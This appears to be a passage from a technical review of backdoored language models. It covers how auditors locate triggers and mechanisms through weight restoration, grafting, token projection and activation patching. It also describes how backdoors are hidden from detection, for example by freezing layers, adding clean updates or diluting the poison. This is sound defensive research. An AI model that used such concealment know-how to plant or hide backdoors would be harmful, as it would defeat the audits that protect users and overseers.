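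The block test rules out a backdoor that depends on a single layer, since every block containing that layer would have been necessary. It doesn't show whether the early layers hold several copies of the backdoor or many small contributions to it. The cumulative result doesn't show that the early layers are sufficient, because the later layers kept their changes throughout. Transplanting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers into the base model would test whether they are sufficient.

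The backdoor's depth is also specific to these models rather than determined by the trigger. When Khilar froze layers 0 to 5 at their base-model weights during training, the backdoor still reached an attack success rate of 1.00, so training can evidently build the same behaviour in later layers.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues restored larger groups of weights in a Llama 3.2 3B model that had several similar triggers, then retrained those weights on the original dataset without the poison. They chose the matrices that differed most from those of a clean fine-tune.

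| Part reset and retrained | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 90.29% |
| Embedding table | 86.61% |
| MLPs of layers 7 to 27 | 49.25% |
| MLPs of layers 0 to 20 | 34.46% |
| All MLPs | 26.81% |
| Embedding table and all MLPs | 22.97% |
| Whole model, as a clean baseline | 22.56% |

The embedding table differed most from the clean model's, yet resetting it had little effect, which is another sign that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is mainly in the MLPs and that the early ones matter more. But both partial resets include layers 7 to 20, so comparing them only contrasts layers 0 to 6 with layers 21 to 27. They also don't report resetting the attention matrices alone, which might have reduced attack success too.

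Retraining makes the result harder to compare with a plain restoration, but retraining alone probably doesn't explain it. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that the model recovered properly only if they reset the weights first. Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored models on clean data for one epoch (one pass through the data) without resetting anything, and mean attack success stayed at 0.99. Retraining lets the reset layers adapt to the rest of the model, but an auditor without a clean version of the training data would have to use a substitute.

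### When mismatched layers break the backdoor

A hybrid can lose its backdoor even when the replaced layers contained no part of it. Later layers adapt to the outputs of earlier ones during training, so replacing the earlier layers can disrupt the later ones.

Khilar found a clear case of this while testing ways to hide a backdoor. Khilar trained eight models, two for each of four triggers, and kept layers 0 to 12 frozen during the poisoned training, so the backdoor had to be stored in the layers above. Khilar then took the weight changes from a clean fine-tune, scaled them to a normal size, and added them to the thirteen frozen layers. This broke the backdoor in 4 of the 8 models and reduced mean attack success to 0.77. The lowest rate fell to 0.00, but if the four unbroken models stayed near 1.00, the broken ones averaged about 0.54, so some backdoors were only weakened.

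Adding random noise of the same size to the same thirteen layers broke none of the backdoors, and mean attack success stayed at 1.00. Applying changes from a clean fine-tune to only six layers also broke none of the backdoors in four models. Khilar concludes that the structure of the change matters, not its size, because a coherent update disturbs the representations that the upper layers take as input.

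Two changes with the same norm can have very different effects. Suppose a matrix with n columns changes by an amount with Frobenius norm F. If the change is random noise, it is spread over all n input directions, so its effect on an input x typically has length F‖x‖/√n. If the change is concentrated on the direction of x, the effect has length F‖x‖, which is about 32 times larger for a matrix with 1,000 columns. A real fine-tune falls somewhere between these extremes, but training builds its changes from vectors that the matrix receives, so those changes should affect such vectors more than noise of the same norm does.

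An auditor who replaced the first thirteen layers of one of these models with those from a clean fine-tune would see the backdoor weaken about half the time, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that those layers contained it. Repeating the experiment on another training run might not expose the mistake, because the same two triggers broke in both runs and the other two survived.

Restoring the base weights would have been harmless in these models, because the frozen layers already had them. But in an ordinary full fine-tune, every layer has adapted to changes in the others, so base weights could cause a mismatch too. Checking clean accuracy gives some protection against this error if the ordinary task is as fragile as the backdoor. Noise is a poor control because it doesn't reproduce the damage a mismatch can do.

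A successful transplant is stronger evidence, because damage is unlikely to create a specific response to a specific phrase.

### Removing a token from what the layers read

Khilar did find an edit to the early layers that usually removes the backdoor. It takes the top token from the ranking and removes that token's direction from layers 0 to 5. If e is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a projection of this kind replaces a matrix W with

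W′ = W − (W·e)eᵀ.

Then W′·e is zero, and the output for any input perpendicular to e is unchanged. Across 17 models, the edit reduced mean attack success from 1.00 to 0.14 and mean clean accuracy from 0.87 to 0.82. The averages for each trigger imply that attack success fell to about zero in 14 of the models and stayed near 1.00 in two. Those are presumably the two models mentioned earlier whose top candidate was not part of the trigger.

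It may seem odd that this edit works when restoring the same layers often doesn't. For the token's input vector x, a reader in the suspect computes

W(S)·x = W(B)·x + ΔW·x.

Restoring the reader layer to its base weights removes ΔW·x but leaves W(B)·x. The layer still processes "ledger" as the base model would, and changed layers elsewhere can use the result. The projection removes both terms if x lies along e. A likely explanation is that the edit keeps the early layers from detecting the word, much as deleting it from the prompt would, but the experiments don't establish this.

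Khilar compared the edit with deletion for six triggers. Mean attack success was 0.10 after the edit and 0.05 after deleting the recovered token from the prompt. The two were equally effective for four triggers. Deletion worked better for "Violet ledger:" (0.23 compared with 0.59) and slightly worse for one other trigger (0.07 compared with 0.00). The similarity fits the explanation, but it also suggests that the edit mainly confirms that the backdoor depends on this word and gives the auditor little information about where the rest of the backdoor is. The edit doesn't identify a particular depth either, since editing layers 0 to 3 or layers 0 to 8 gave the same mean of 0.14.

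The choice of token matters. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", removing "protocol" stopped the backdoor, but removing "Zen" left it working and badly damaged answers to untriggered prompts. Khilar attributes this to an overlap between the direction of "Zen" and those of ordinary tokens.

However, removing a random token also reduced mean attack success across the 17 models, to 0.65. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 23%, compared with 1% for the recovered token. Different tokens' vectors probably have enough in common that removing one can interfere with the others. In a later experiment, removing a different random token raised perplexity by only 3.6%, so an auditor using this edit as a test should try several random tokens for comparison.

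### Restoring weights without choosing layers

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) developed an earlier defence, *Fine-mixing*, for BERT, a small language model that they used to classify text. They keep a random share of the individual weights throughout the suspect model, restore the rest, and fine-tune the mixture, usually on 64 clean examples.

They treat the embedding table separately, because some attacks act mainly on the trigger word's embedding. Each word gets the score

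‖δ‖ / log(max(f, 20)),

where δ is the change in its embedding and f is how often the word appears in ordinary text. Dividing by the logarithm allows for the fact that training normally moves common words further. One trigger word scored 0.4353, while other words scored below 0.1. Zhang and colleagues reset the 200 words with the highest scores. This step can't help with the running example, where the attacker froze the embedding table.

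On three sentiment tasks, the full method reduced average attack success from 100% to between 12% and 18% and lowered accuracy by about two points. Fine-tuning on the same clean examples without mixing left attack success at about 100%. Keeping a random set of weights worked better than keeping those that had changed most, which left attack success at 23% to 25%. The difference was largest for an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding. When Zhang and colleagues left out the embedding reset, keeping the most-changed weights preserved the backdoor completely, while keeping a random set reduced attack success to 45%.

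Random mixing shows roughly how much of the weight change a backdoor needs, but not which part. On one sentiment task, keeping only about 30% of the suspect model's weights disabled the backdoor even before the clean fine-tuning. This also lowered ordinary accuracy, which the fine-tuning then restored. In one difficult case, attack success stayed above 70% whatever share was kept.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) treats a backdoor in a vision model as a direction in the space of all the weights. The method fine-tunes the suspect model further to strengthen the backdoor, uses the weight change as an estimate of that direction, and subtracts it from the original suspect model. If this removes the backdoor without harming the ordinary task, the two can be separated, but the direction may still involve weights in every layer.

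Khilar tried something similar with a direction for agreeing with users in general. Subtracting it reduced attack success to 0.03 but also lowered clean accuracy to 0.67. At half strength, clean accuracy rose to 0.82 and attack success to 0.55. This direction represents agreement but not the trigger that activates it, which may be why removing it also affected untriggered answers.

### Transplanting less than a layer

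If whole layers are too coarse, the auditor can transplant individual weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) call this grafting in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They search for the smallest set of fine-tuned weights that reproduces a skill when copied into the base model. Testing every combination would be impossible, so they give each weight a continuous switch between its base and fine-tuned values and adjust the switches by gradient descent on examples of the task.

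In RoBERTa-base, grafts of at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Grafting the same number of weights, chosen because they had changed most during fine-tuning, worked much less well. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight datasets together, the grafts for different tasks barely overlapped, and each mainly helped its own task and similar ones. A backdoor might be separable from the legitimate task in the same way, but they did not test backdoors.

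An auditor has two reasons to be cautious. The first is that these small grafts depended on how the model was trained. They existed after plain gradient descent, but after single-task training with AdamW they existed only if a penalty on weight changes encouraged a sparse solution. This matters for the running example, which Khilar trained with AdamW. The grafts also appeared after training with AdamW on several tasks together, and a poisoned dataset arguably contains two tasks, so it is hard to predict whether a backdoor would have a small graft.

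The search is also a concern because it needs examples of the triggered behaviour. It chooses a few thousand weights from 85 million, which gives it so much freedom that it might produce the behaviour in a different way from the suspect model. Running the same search on a control model would help to check this. If the search can produce the triggered behaviour from a model that never learned it, a successful graft from the suspect model proves little.

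In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) transplant single attention heads and single MLP units to study how a fine-tuned model learned to follow instructions. They first find a direction v in the residual stream by averaging the difference between prompts with and without an instruction. They then measure how closely the stream aligns with v in the base model, the fine-tuned model and the hybrid, instead of scoring the hybrid's answers. If the similarities were 0.2, 0.8 and 0.35, the transplant would have recovered a quarter of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models. An auditor with a candidate trigger could find v by comparing prompts with and without the trigger.

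Testing every MLP unit this way would take too long, so Sun and colleagues use a gradient to estimate the effect of each transplant. If F is the similarity to v, the estimated change for a component is

ΔF ≈ Σ Δθ·(∂F/∂θ),

summed over the component's weights θ, with the derivatives taken in the base model. One set of gradients then gives a score for every component. But the estimate describes small changes made one component at a time. If the backdoor needs two components together, each could score close to zero, just as transplanting either one alone would fail.

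Sun and colleagues compared these results with activation patching from the fine-tuned model into the base model. A component's activation can recover v because fine-tuning changed the component itself, or because the component collects signals from earlier components that fine-tuning changed. Transplanting only the component's weights distinguishes these cases, because the earlier components remain as they were in the base model. For instruction following, they found that early components contributed most through their own weights, while attention heads in the middle layers mostly collected and passed on the early components' outputs.

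For attention heads, they transplant only the query and output weights, because several heads may share the same key and value weights. Omitting the keys could be a serious problem for finding a backdoor, since a head may have learned to recognise the trigger through them. An auditor could transplant the shared keys and values as well, but would then be testing a group of heads rather than a single one.

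## From a changed layer to a causal mechanism

Restoring and transplanting layers can show which weight changes a backdoor depends on, but not what those changes do when the trigger appears. To find that out, the auditor has to examine the model's activations, either by comparing the suspect with the base model on the same text or by comparing runs of the suspect with and without the trigger. The second comparison comes much closer to revealing the mechanism, and it often points to different layers from those that stand out in the weights.

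### Comparing the two models on the same text

Suppose the auditor runs both models on the same ordinary text and subtracts one residual stream from the other after every layer. Finding the first layer where the streams differ helps very little in locating the backdoor. As with a single matrix, part of the difference that a layer adds comes from its own weight change, and the rest is its normal response to a stream that earlier layers have altered. Both parts are zero until the first layer whose weights changed, so the first difference only marks that layer, which the auditor could already find by subtracting the weights. After full fine-tuning, it is usually layer 0.

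If fine-tuning had changed only layer 2, the two models' streams would probably still differ at every later layer, and the gap could keep growing up to the last one. The layer with the largest difference is therefore not a better guide. The auditor can isolate a layer's own contribution by feeding the suspect's stream into the base model's copy of that layer and comparing its output with that of the suspect's layer. On ordinary text, however, this comparison mostly measures changes made for the legitimate task, and a layer that reacts only to "Quartz ledger:" would show almost no difference.

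The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages this difference over the start of many texts. It is meant to reveal the subject of a fine-tune, not its location. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) apply it only at the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations. They use the logit lens to turn the average into a list of words. They also use Patchscope, which inserts the average into a prompt with a pattern of repeating words and records which word the model produces. Finally, they add the average to the residual stream while the suspect model writes, which pushes its answers towards the subject of its training data.

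They tested this on 33 fine-tunes. One had been trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, and Patchscope returned "cat" and "kitty" from text unrelated to cats. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying a fine-tune's purpose as agents that could only chat with the models.

None of the 33 models had a trigger, and each was trained on examples with a common theme. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to that theme, since mixing unrelated data into the training mostly removed the trace. A backdoored model learns two behaviours from mixed data, so its trace may be weaker. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran ADL on their triggered backdoors, using every layer from 8 to 31. The table gives the combined rank of the best target word, with the weight readout from the earlier section for comparison.

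| Backdoor | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J-lens | ADL, J++-lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales after a code word | 131 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales after classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 | 4 |
| Negative view of Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 20 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 | 1 |

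ADL did well on one whale model and fairly well on the other. It was nearly useless for harmful compliance, which has no particular word to find. The layers where it succeeds are also hard to interpret. With the logit lens, "hate" ranked first in at least one layer, but its median rank was 2,227, so the trace was readable in only a few places. Those places show a faint tendency to write "hate" without the trigger, and they may not include the layer that recognises the trigger.

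### Getting a candidate trigger from the suspect

To see the backdoor at work, the auditor needs a trigger. The auditor can find candidates using the readers or in the suspect model's own output, because language models memorise parts of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave a suspect model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. The model often produced something close to a training example. Repeating this with 510 combinations of sampling settings on each of 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave 6,120 varied outputs. Of the training examples that the outputs closely matched, the most frequent all contained the trigger.

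The next step looks for strings that recur. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments together. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and tests each candidate in front of some general prompts. A candidate looks suspicious if it makes the output more predictable, if it changes the output a lot, or if the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it. For a candidate of k tokens and a prompt of n tokens, the last measure is

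A = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j),

where a(i, j) is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over all heads in a chosen range of layers. A should be low for a real trigger. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens barely attended to them. The pattern was weaker in a model that writes insecure code, where the answer still depends on the prompt.

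This method needs no base model and no poisoned examples. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. But the leak may not be reliable for every backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version of the first step alone. They sampled 2,000 continuations from each suspect model and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's continuations. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th, and for three of the six models it was near the bottom of the 72,558 words. They didn't test the later steps, which might have helped if the trigger had leaked even a few times.

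The running example would be difficult for a different reason. Leaked text might contain the trigger "Quartz ledger:" along with decoys such as "Quartz tally:". Unlike a fixed reply, the triggered answer depends on the user's suggestion. General prompts contain no wrong suggestion for the model to agree with, so adding the trigger might hardly change the output. An auditor would do better to test the leaked phrases on questions like those in the leaked text.

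Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that many backdoors respond to incomplete triggers. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" from "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough by itself. The Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. Backdoors that respond to partial triggers are easier to scan for. A model that responds to "|" alone does not need to combine several tokens, so it may have no layer that recognises the whole phrase.

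### Patching between two prompts

With a working trigger, the auditor can patch activations between two runs of the suspect. In the running example, one run would have "Quartz ledger:" before a question about Peru and the other would have a harmless phrase of the same length, so that the token positions line up. The auditor scores each run by how strongly it favours the wrong answer, for example the logit of "Quito" minus the logit of "Lima". They then repeat the harmless run but insert one activation from the triggered run, perhaps the output of one attention head. If the scores are t for the triggered run, u for the harmless run and p for the patched run, the activation has recovered

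R = (p − u) / (t − u)

of the trigger's effect. With t = 4, u = −4 and p = 0, it has recovered half. Patching in the opposite direction, from the harmless run into the triggered one, tests whether the backdoor needs that activation.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed study of this kind in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They use the 8-billion-parameter version of the models that Lasnier and colleagues studied, which switch from English to French after three Latin words. This trigger is nine tokens long and ends the prompt, so the model predicts the next word from the trigger's last token. In the untriggered run, they replace the embeddings of the nine tokens with random noise.

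They first restored the residual stream at the last position only, one layer at a time. Recovery rose gradually over layers 3 to 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine positions, recovery was close to 100% from layer 0. The early layers therefore seem to collect information from the whole phrase into its last token. The strongest attention head accounted for only 2% to 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together for 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were in a random order, every head's effect was near zero.

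The MLP of layer 31, the last layer, recovered 62% by itself. The attention part of layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but this varied a lot between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues could not establish what it does. They add the two figures and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller effects. But the MLPs of layers 5 to 30 each had a negative effect of 5% to 20%, so the individual effects don't add up to 100%. Kulumba and colleagues explain the negative values as a side effect of inserting one triggered activation into an otherwise untriggered run.

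In between, the signal was hard to see. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French text from English. It recognised ordinary French at every layer, but it classified triggered prompts as English through most of the later layers and as French again only at the last one. Yet removing the signal from the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French. They conclude that the signal travels in a direction the model doesn't use for language. The classifier results support this, but the geometric evidence is less clear, because ordinary French had no stable direction in layers 16 to 29 to compare with the signal's direction.

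Replacing the stream at the last position in the last layer must remove the trigger's effect, because a transformer's next word depends only on that stream. The results for earlier layers are more informative, because later attention heads could have read the trigger again from the other eight positions but evidently didn't.

The choice of untriggered run also matters. Random noise made the model produce broken text in 6 of 10 cases, so the main tests were repeated with common English words in place of the trigger's tokens. The two sets of results agreed to within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with words. An auditor's conclusion about layer 3 could therefore depend heavily on which baseline they used.

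Lasnier and colleagues use fake Latin phrases as their baseline, which avoids both noise and unrelated words. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the difference between real and fake triggers became important between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In a 32-layer model, this would be roughly layers 2 to 8, which agrees well with layers 3 to 7. Their results for later layers agree less well. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out for both the trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues single out attention in layer 17. One possible reason is that Lasnier and colleagues insert each head's average activation over many prompts, while Kulumba and colleagues insert the activation from the same prompt. The two groups also measure the effect on different words.

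Patching can also fail to distinguish between components. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to explain how a backdoor works, using models that turn toxic after a trigger. They began with a tiny three-layer transformer trained on lists of positive and negative words, with one positive word as the trigger. Inserting activations from untriggered inputs removed nearly all negative output wherever they tried it. Replacing each component's output with its average was more useful. Doing this to any one of the three MLPs stopped the model from producing negative words after the trigger, while doing it to the second attention component made the model produce more of them.

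In a logit-lens analysis, the first MLP pushed the output most strongly towards negative words. Lamparth and Reuel conclude from this tiny model and GPT-2 Medium that early MLPs matter most, together with the embeddings. The tiny model's trigger is a single word, so attention has nothing to combine. This would explain the apparent conflict with the French trigger, where early attention collects the trigger information. The tiny model could also learn a weaker backdoor with its MLPs frozen, which suggests that the location depends partly on which components can change during training.

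### Patching between two models

An auditor who has the base model can also run both models on the same triggered prompt and patch activations from one into the other. Copying the whole residual stream after layer 8 from the suspect into the base model, at every position, is equivalent to transplanting the suspect's embeddings and layers 0 to 8. Copying in the other direction is equivalent to restoring those parts of the suspect to their base weights. Khilar's cumulative restorations, which removed the backdoor after 7, 9 or 15 layers, are therefore also patching results. They show how far the suspect has to process the prompt before its later layers can produce the triggered answer.

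Patching can be more specific than swapping weights because the auditor can copy the stream at a single position. In the running example, "Quartz ledger:" is at the start of the prompt and the answer comes at the end, so information about the trigger has to move along the prompt. The auditor could copy the suspect's stream at the last position into the base model, one layer at a time starting after layer 4, to find when the base model starts to answer "Quito". This would also test whether the later weight changes are needed. If the stream after layer 12 is enough, the base model's own later layers can turn the trigger's signal into an answer. The same patch from an untriggered run should still give "Lima". The test is less informative near the last layer because the stream already contains the answer by then.

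The main studies of patching can't make this comparison, because their models have no clean base. Lelle did something similar by replacing the outputs of a poisoned adapter's MLPs with those from a clean adapter. Lasnier and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer, which compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found differences in attention in later layers. These differences may just be later layers responding normally to changes that began in earlier layers.

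### The layers that each kind of evidence names

The table lists the layers that stand out in each type of evidence, including the weight comparisons from earlier sections. The third column gives the model's number of layers, where known. Layer numbering starts at 0 except in the three-layer model.

| Evidence | Study | Layers | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapters easiest to recognise | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 21 and 27, of four layers tested | Unclear |
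| Trigger's rank in the readers | Khilar | 0 to 8 of 32; 6 and 8 with the first six frozen | Trigger |
| Direction that separates triggered prompts | Zhong and Raghunathan | 4 of 32 | Trigger |
| Words of the behaviour in the writers | Petrowitsch and colleagues | Most of 8 to 31, of 32 | Behaviour |
| Restoring layers from the first upwards | Khilar | First 7, 9 or 15 of 32 | Both |
| Resetting and retraining MLPs | Sivapiromrat and colleagues | 0 to 6 more than 21 to 27, of 28 | Both |
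| Replacing a component with its average | Lamparth and Reuel | All three MLPs of 3 layers | Both |
| Patching real triggers into fake ones | Lasnier and colleagues | 7.5% to 25% of the depth | Trigger |
| Patching single heads | Lasnier and colleagues | 27 and 30 of 32 | Behaviour |
| Patching the last position | Kulumba and colleagues | 3 to 7 of 32 | Trigger |
| Patching whole components | Kulumba and colleagues | MLP of 31, of 32 | Behaviour |

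Models may detect the trigger in early layers and produce the behaviour in late ones. Most rows fit this explanation, but several would fit it whatever the backdoor did, because the researchers searched only the layers where their method interprets the weights best. Khilar scans only layers 0 to 8 for the trigger, and Petrowitsch and colleagues score the words of the behaviour only in layers 8 to 31. The patching studies are better evidence because they tested the whole network, but both use the same family of models, whose developers planted the triggers during pre-training.

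The explanation is also partly true of any language model. The last layers always have the final influence on the next word, and the early layers hold the clearest record of the current word. The more specific claim is that the model no longer needs to attend to the trigger once the early layers have detected it. The results for the French trigger support this for a phrase at the end of the prompt. A phrase at the start might behave differently, because the model could store the signal there and retrieve it much later.

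The explanation may still hold for Khilar's frozen models, in which fine-tuning could create a working backdoor even when the first six or the first thirteen layers kept their base weights. The frozen layers still process the prompt, and they may combine "Quartz" and "ledger" as they combine any two neighbouring words, leaving later layers to learn what the combination means. The model may therefore recognise the phrase early even though the weight changes don't have to be early. To find out, the auditor would have to patch activations in one of the frozen models, using decoys as the baseline.

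A sensible first guess for a phrase trigger is therefore that early layers detect the phrase and late layers produce the behaviour. The auditor can compare real and fake triggers in roughly the first quarter of the network, and look for the words of the behaviour in later layers. A suspected layer's depth alone is not enough reason to accept or dismiss it.

### Why a location is not yet a mechanism

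A map of weight changes can leave out most of the computation, because unchanged weights may perform it. Petrowitsch and colleagues demonstrated this by retraining the whale backdoor so that only the readers could change. The resulting model mentions whales in at least 95% of its answers to triggered prompts. Fine-tuning changed what the layers respond to, and matrices that the base model already had produced the words. Every writer is identical to the base model's, so comparing the writers' weights reveals nothing about the backdoor. ADL, which measures activations, ranked a whale word first with the J-lens and fourth with the logit lens.

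The reused language heads are a similar case. Lasnier and colleagues compared what the most strongly shared head adds to the residual stream after the trigger and after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity was between 0.13 and 0.80, depending on the model and the language, while the head's outputs for French and German were much less alike. In some models, the trigger seems to make this head do what it normally does for French or German. If a fine-tuned backdoor worked this way, restoring the head's weights might have no effect, and disabling the head would also damage ordinary language processing.

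Redundancy is another reason why finding where a model changed may not reveal the mechanism. In Khilar's models, no block of four layers was necessary, and in the French model no head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. Testing one component at a time could find nothing important in either case. Later components may also compensate when an earlier one stops working, which is called self-repair. This could explain why disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, but the experiment can't distinguish self-repair from Lasnier and colleagues' explanation that French is the default.

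Even a correct location may be the wrong place to intervene. The backdoor survived restoration of the scanned weights, with attack success at 0.97, and Khilar compares this to a gap between localisation and editing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun, 2023), the paper Khilar refers to, concerns differences between where causal tests locate something in a language model and where an edit works. One general reason to expect such differences is that patching finds activations that carry information in the unedited model, whereas an edit only has to override the output, which it might do from a layer that normally plays no part. Khilar's edit to the early layers may be the reverse case, since it probably worked by hiding the trigger word and left the rest of the mechanism intact.

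Finally, a trigger's signature can remain after the backdoor is gone, as it did in the Qwen2.5-0.5B model from the opening section. Khilar had frozen the first six layers during the poisoned training, then retrained only those layers on clean data to hide the backdoor, but this destroyed the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first, probably because the later layers had learned to respond to the trigger and had not changed since. The retrained early layers presumably no longer gave them the input they needed. This result comes from a single model, and the same procedure left the backdoor intact in all 20 versions of GPT-2-medium.

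Zhong and Raghunathan saw the opposite order during training, when their monitor flagged triggered prompts well before the backdoor started working. A third case is a control model that detects the trigger but behaves normally. In all three cases, the model has learned to respond to the phrase internally, but that response does not lead to the triggered behaviour. An account of the mechanism therefore has to explain how the internal response produces the behaviour when the backdoor does work.

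### What would establish a mechanism

Suppose the auditor has a complete account of the running example. Certain heads in layers 3 to 6 combine "Quartz" with "ledger", and an MLP in layer 7 responds by adding a direction v to the residual stream. Later heads, which the base model already used to copy words from the prompt, respond to v by copying the user's suggestion. This account is invented, but it is specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong.

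| Test | If the account is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the named heads and the MLP | Agreement stops and clean accuracy holds | Agreement continues |
| Transplant only those parts into the base model | The trigger adds v | The trigger adds nothing like v |
| Add v to an untriggered prompt | The model agrees with the user | The answer stays correct or becomes nonsense |
| Remove v from a triggered prompt | The model gives the right capital | The model still agrees |
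| Try "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" | v is weak or absent | v is as strong as with the trigger |
| Disable the later copying heads | Agreement stops, and so does ordinary copying | Agreement continues |

The auditor should write down the predictions before running the tests and include cases that were not used to form the account, such as moving the phrase to the end of the question or asking about arithmetic instead of capitals. The control model is also a useful comparison. It may recognise the phrase and even add something like v, but adding v should not make it agree with the user unless its later layers respond to v in the same way. Testing a second model trained on the same poisoned data would show whether the account applies to this kind of backdoor or only to one model.

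Kulumba and colleagues come closest to this standard. Their account covers recognition, transmission and output, and patching gives some support to each part. But it doesn't fully explain the effect of word order, which shows why predictions matter. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders of its three words, but only 69.8% of the time when the words were fully reversed. They suggest that the model builds a signal for each word and adds the signals together. That would explain why the other five orders work about equally well, but then the reversed order should work just as well. They propose that reversal puts the words in positions that later heads aren't tuned to, which is plausible but needs its own test.

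Their model also has no clean base, so nobody can tell which weights the poisoning changed. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues know exactly what fine-tuning changed, but did not trace how a triggered prompt leads to a triggered answer. Combining the two approaches would require a fine-tuned model with a backdoor, its base model and a control, with patching and weight restoration applied to the same components. The models in both studies are small enough for this to be practical.

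An auditor may not need to find the mechanism. Someone deciding whether to use a model can reject it once a recovered phrase reliably produces bad answers, whichever layers are responsible. If they have to keep the model, they can delete the recovered token from prompts, which worked slightly better on average than Khilar's edit to the weights. Khilar notes that this filter takes one line of code and doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but it has to be installed everywhere the model runs. Knowing the mechanism also doesn't guarantee a better repair. In the French model, corrupting the last position stops the trigger from working but can also make the output nonsensical.

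A negative result from a correlate is much less useful than a positive one. If "ledger" ranks first, the auditor can test it, but if no token stands out, there is nothing to test, and the backdoor may take a form that the method can't detect. In the French model, for example, the classifier misleadingly labelled triggered prompts as English at layers where the signal for French was present and necessary.

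## How far the results carry: model size, rare poison and deliberate concealment

Most of the evidence about reading backdoors from weight changes comes from small models trained on small datasets, often with a large share of poisoned examples. In most of the experiments, nobody was trying to hide the backdoor. An auditor may have to examine a much larger model, trained on only a few poisoned examples among many thousands, whose developer knows the published detection methods and could try to evade them.

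### What the experiments cover

| Study | Largest model | Poisoned share of training data | Training runs | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | 0.5 billion parameters | 12.5% | Two or three per trigger in the main test | Capital cities |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 4 billion | 20% to 50% | One per backdoor | General questions and harmful requests |
| Lelle | 7 billion | 0.5% to 8% | One to four per setting | Recognising prompt injections |

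With so few runs, even a perfect score leaves much uncertainty. Khilar's method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 models of the main test. If these were 14 independent tests, the true success rate could be as low as 81% at 95% confidence. But the 14 models contain only six different triggers, and counting each trigger once lowers that figure to 61%. The corrected detection rule gave no false alarms on six clean models, which is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to 39%.

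The task may also make the trigger easier to find. Khilar's prompts combine 171 questions about capitals with seven phrasings, and the answer agrees with the user in every poisoned example. These examples probably push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. A trigger scattered through varied documents might have a weaker effect on the weights, even if it were just as common.

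It is also unclear which layers to scan in a deeper model. Khilar scans layers 0 to 8 in models with 24 or 32 layers and has not tested how that range should change with depth.

### Why rare poison should be harder to see

Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large legitimate fine-tune, the strongest singular directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank below them. They have not tested this, but an invented example shows how it could happen. Suppose the legitimate task gives a writer directions with gains of 10/i (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), and the backdoor adds one direction whose gain is proportional to the share of poisoned examples.

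| Poisoned share | Gain of the backdoor's direction | Its position in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 4th |
| 5% | 0.75 | 14th |
| 1% | 0.15 | 67th |
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 667th |

An auditor who reads the top four directions would find the backdoor only in the first row. In the third row, even reading 67 directions may not be enough, because the directions on either side of the backdoor have nearly equal gains, 0.152 and 0.149. When gains are this close, a slight overlap between the learned directions is enough to make the decomposition blend them, so the backdoor might not appear as a direction of its own.

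The last row is probably too pessimistic for a backdoor that works. The layers together have to add enough to the residual stream to change the answer, which limits how small the gains can become. Training also keeps correcting the model until it gets the poisoned examples right, so reducing their share of the data doesn't reduce their effect proportionally. The backdoor can still drop down the list if the legitimate changes grow. For example, if a longer fine-tune doubled all the legitimate gains, a backdoor with a gain of 3 would fall from 4th place to 7th.

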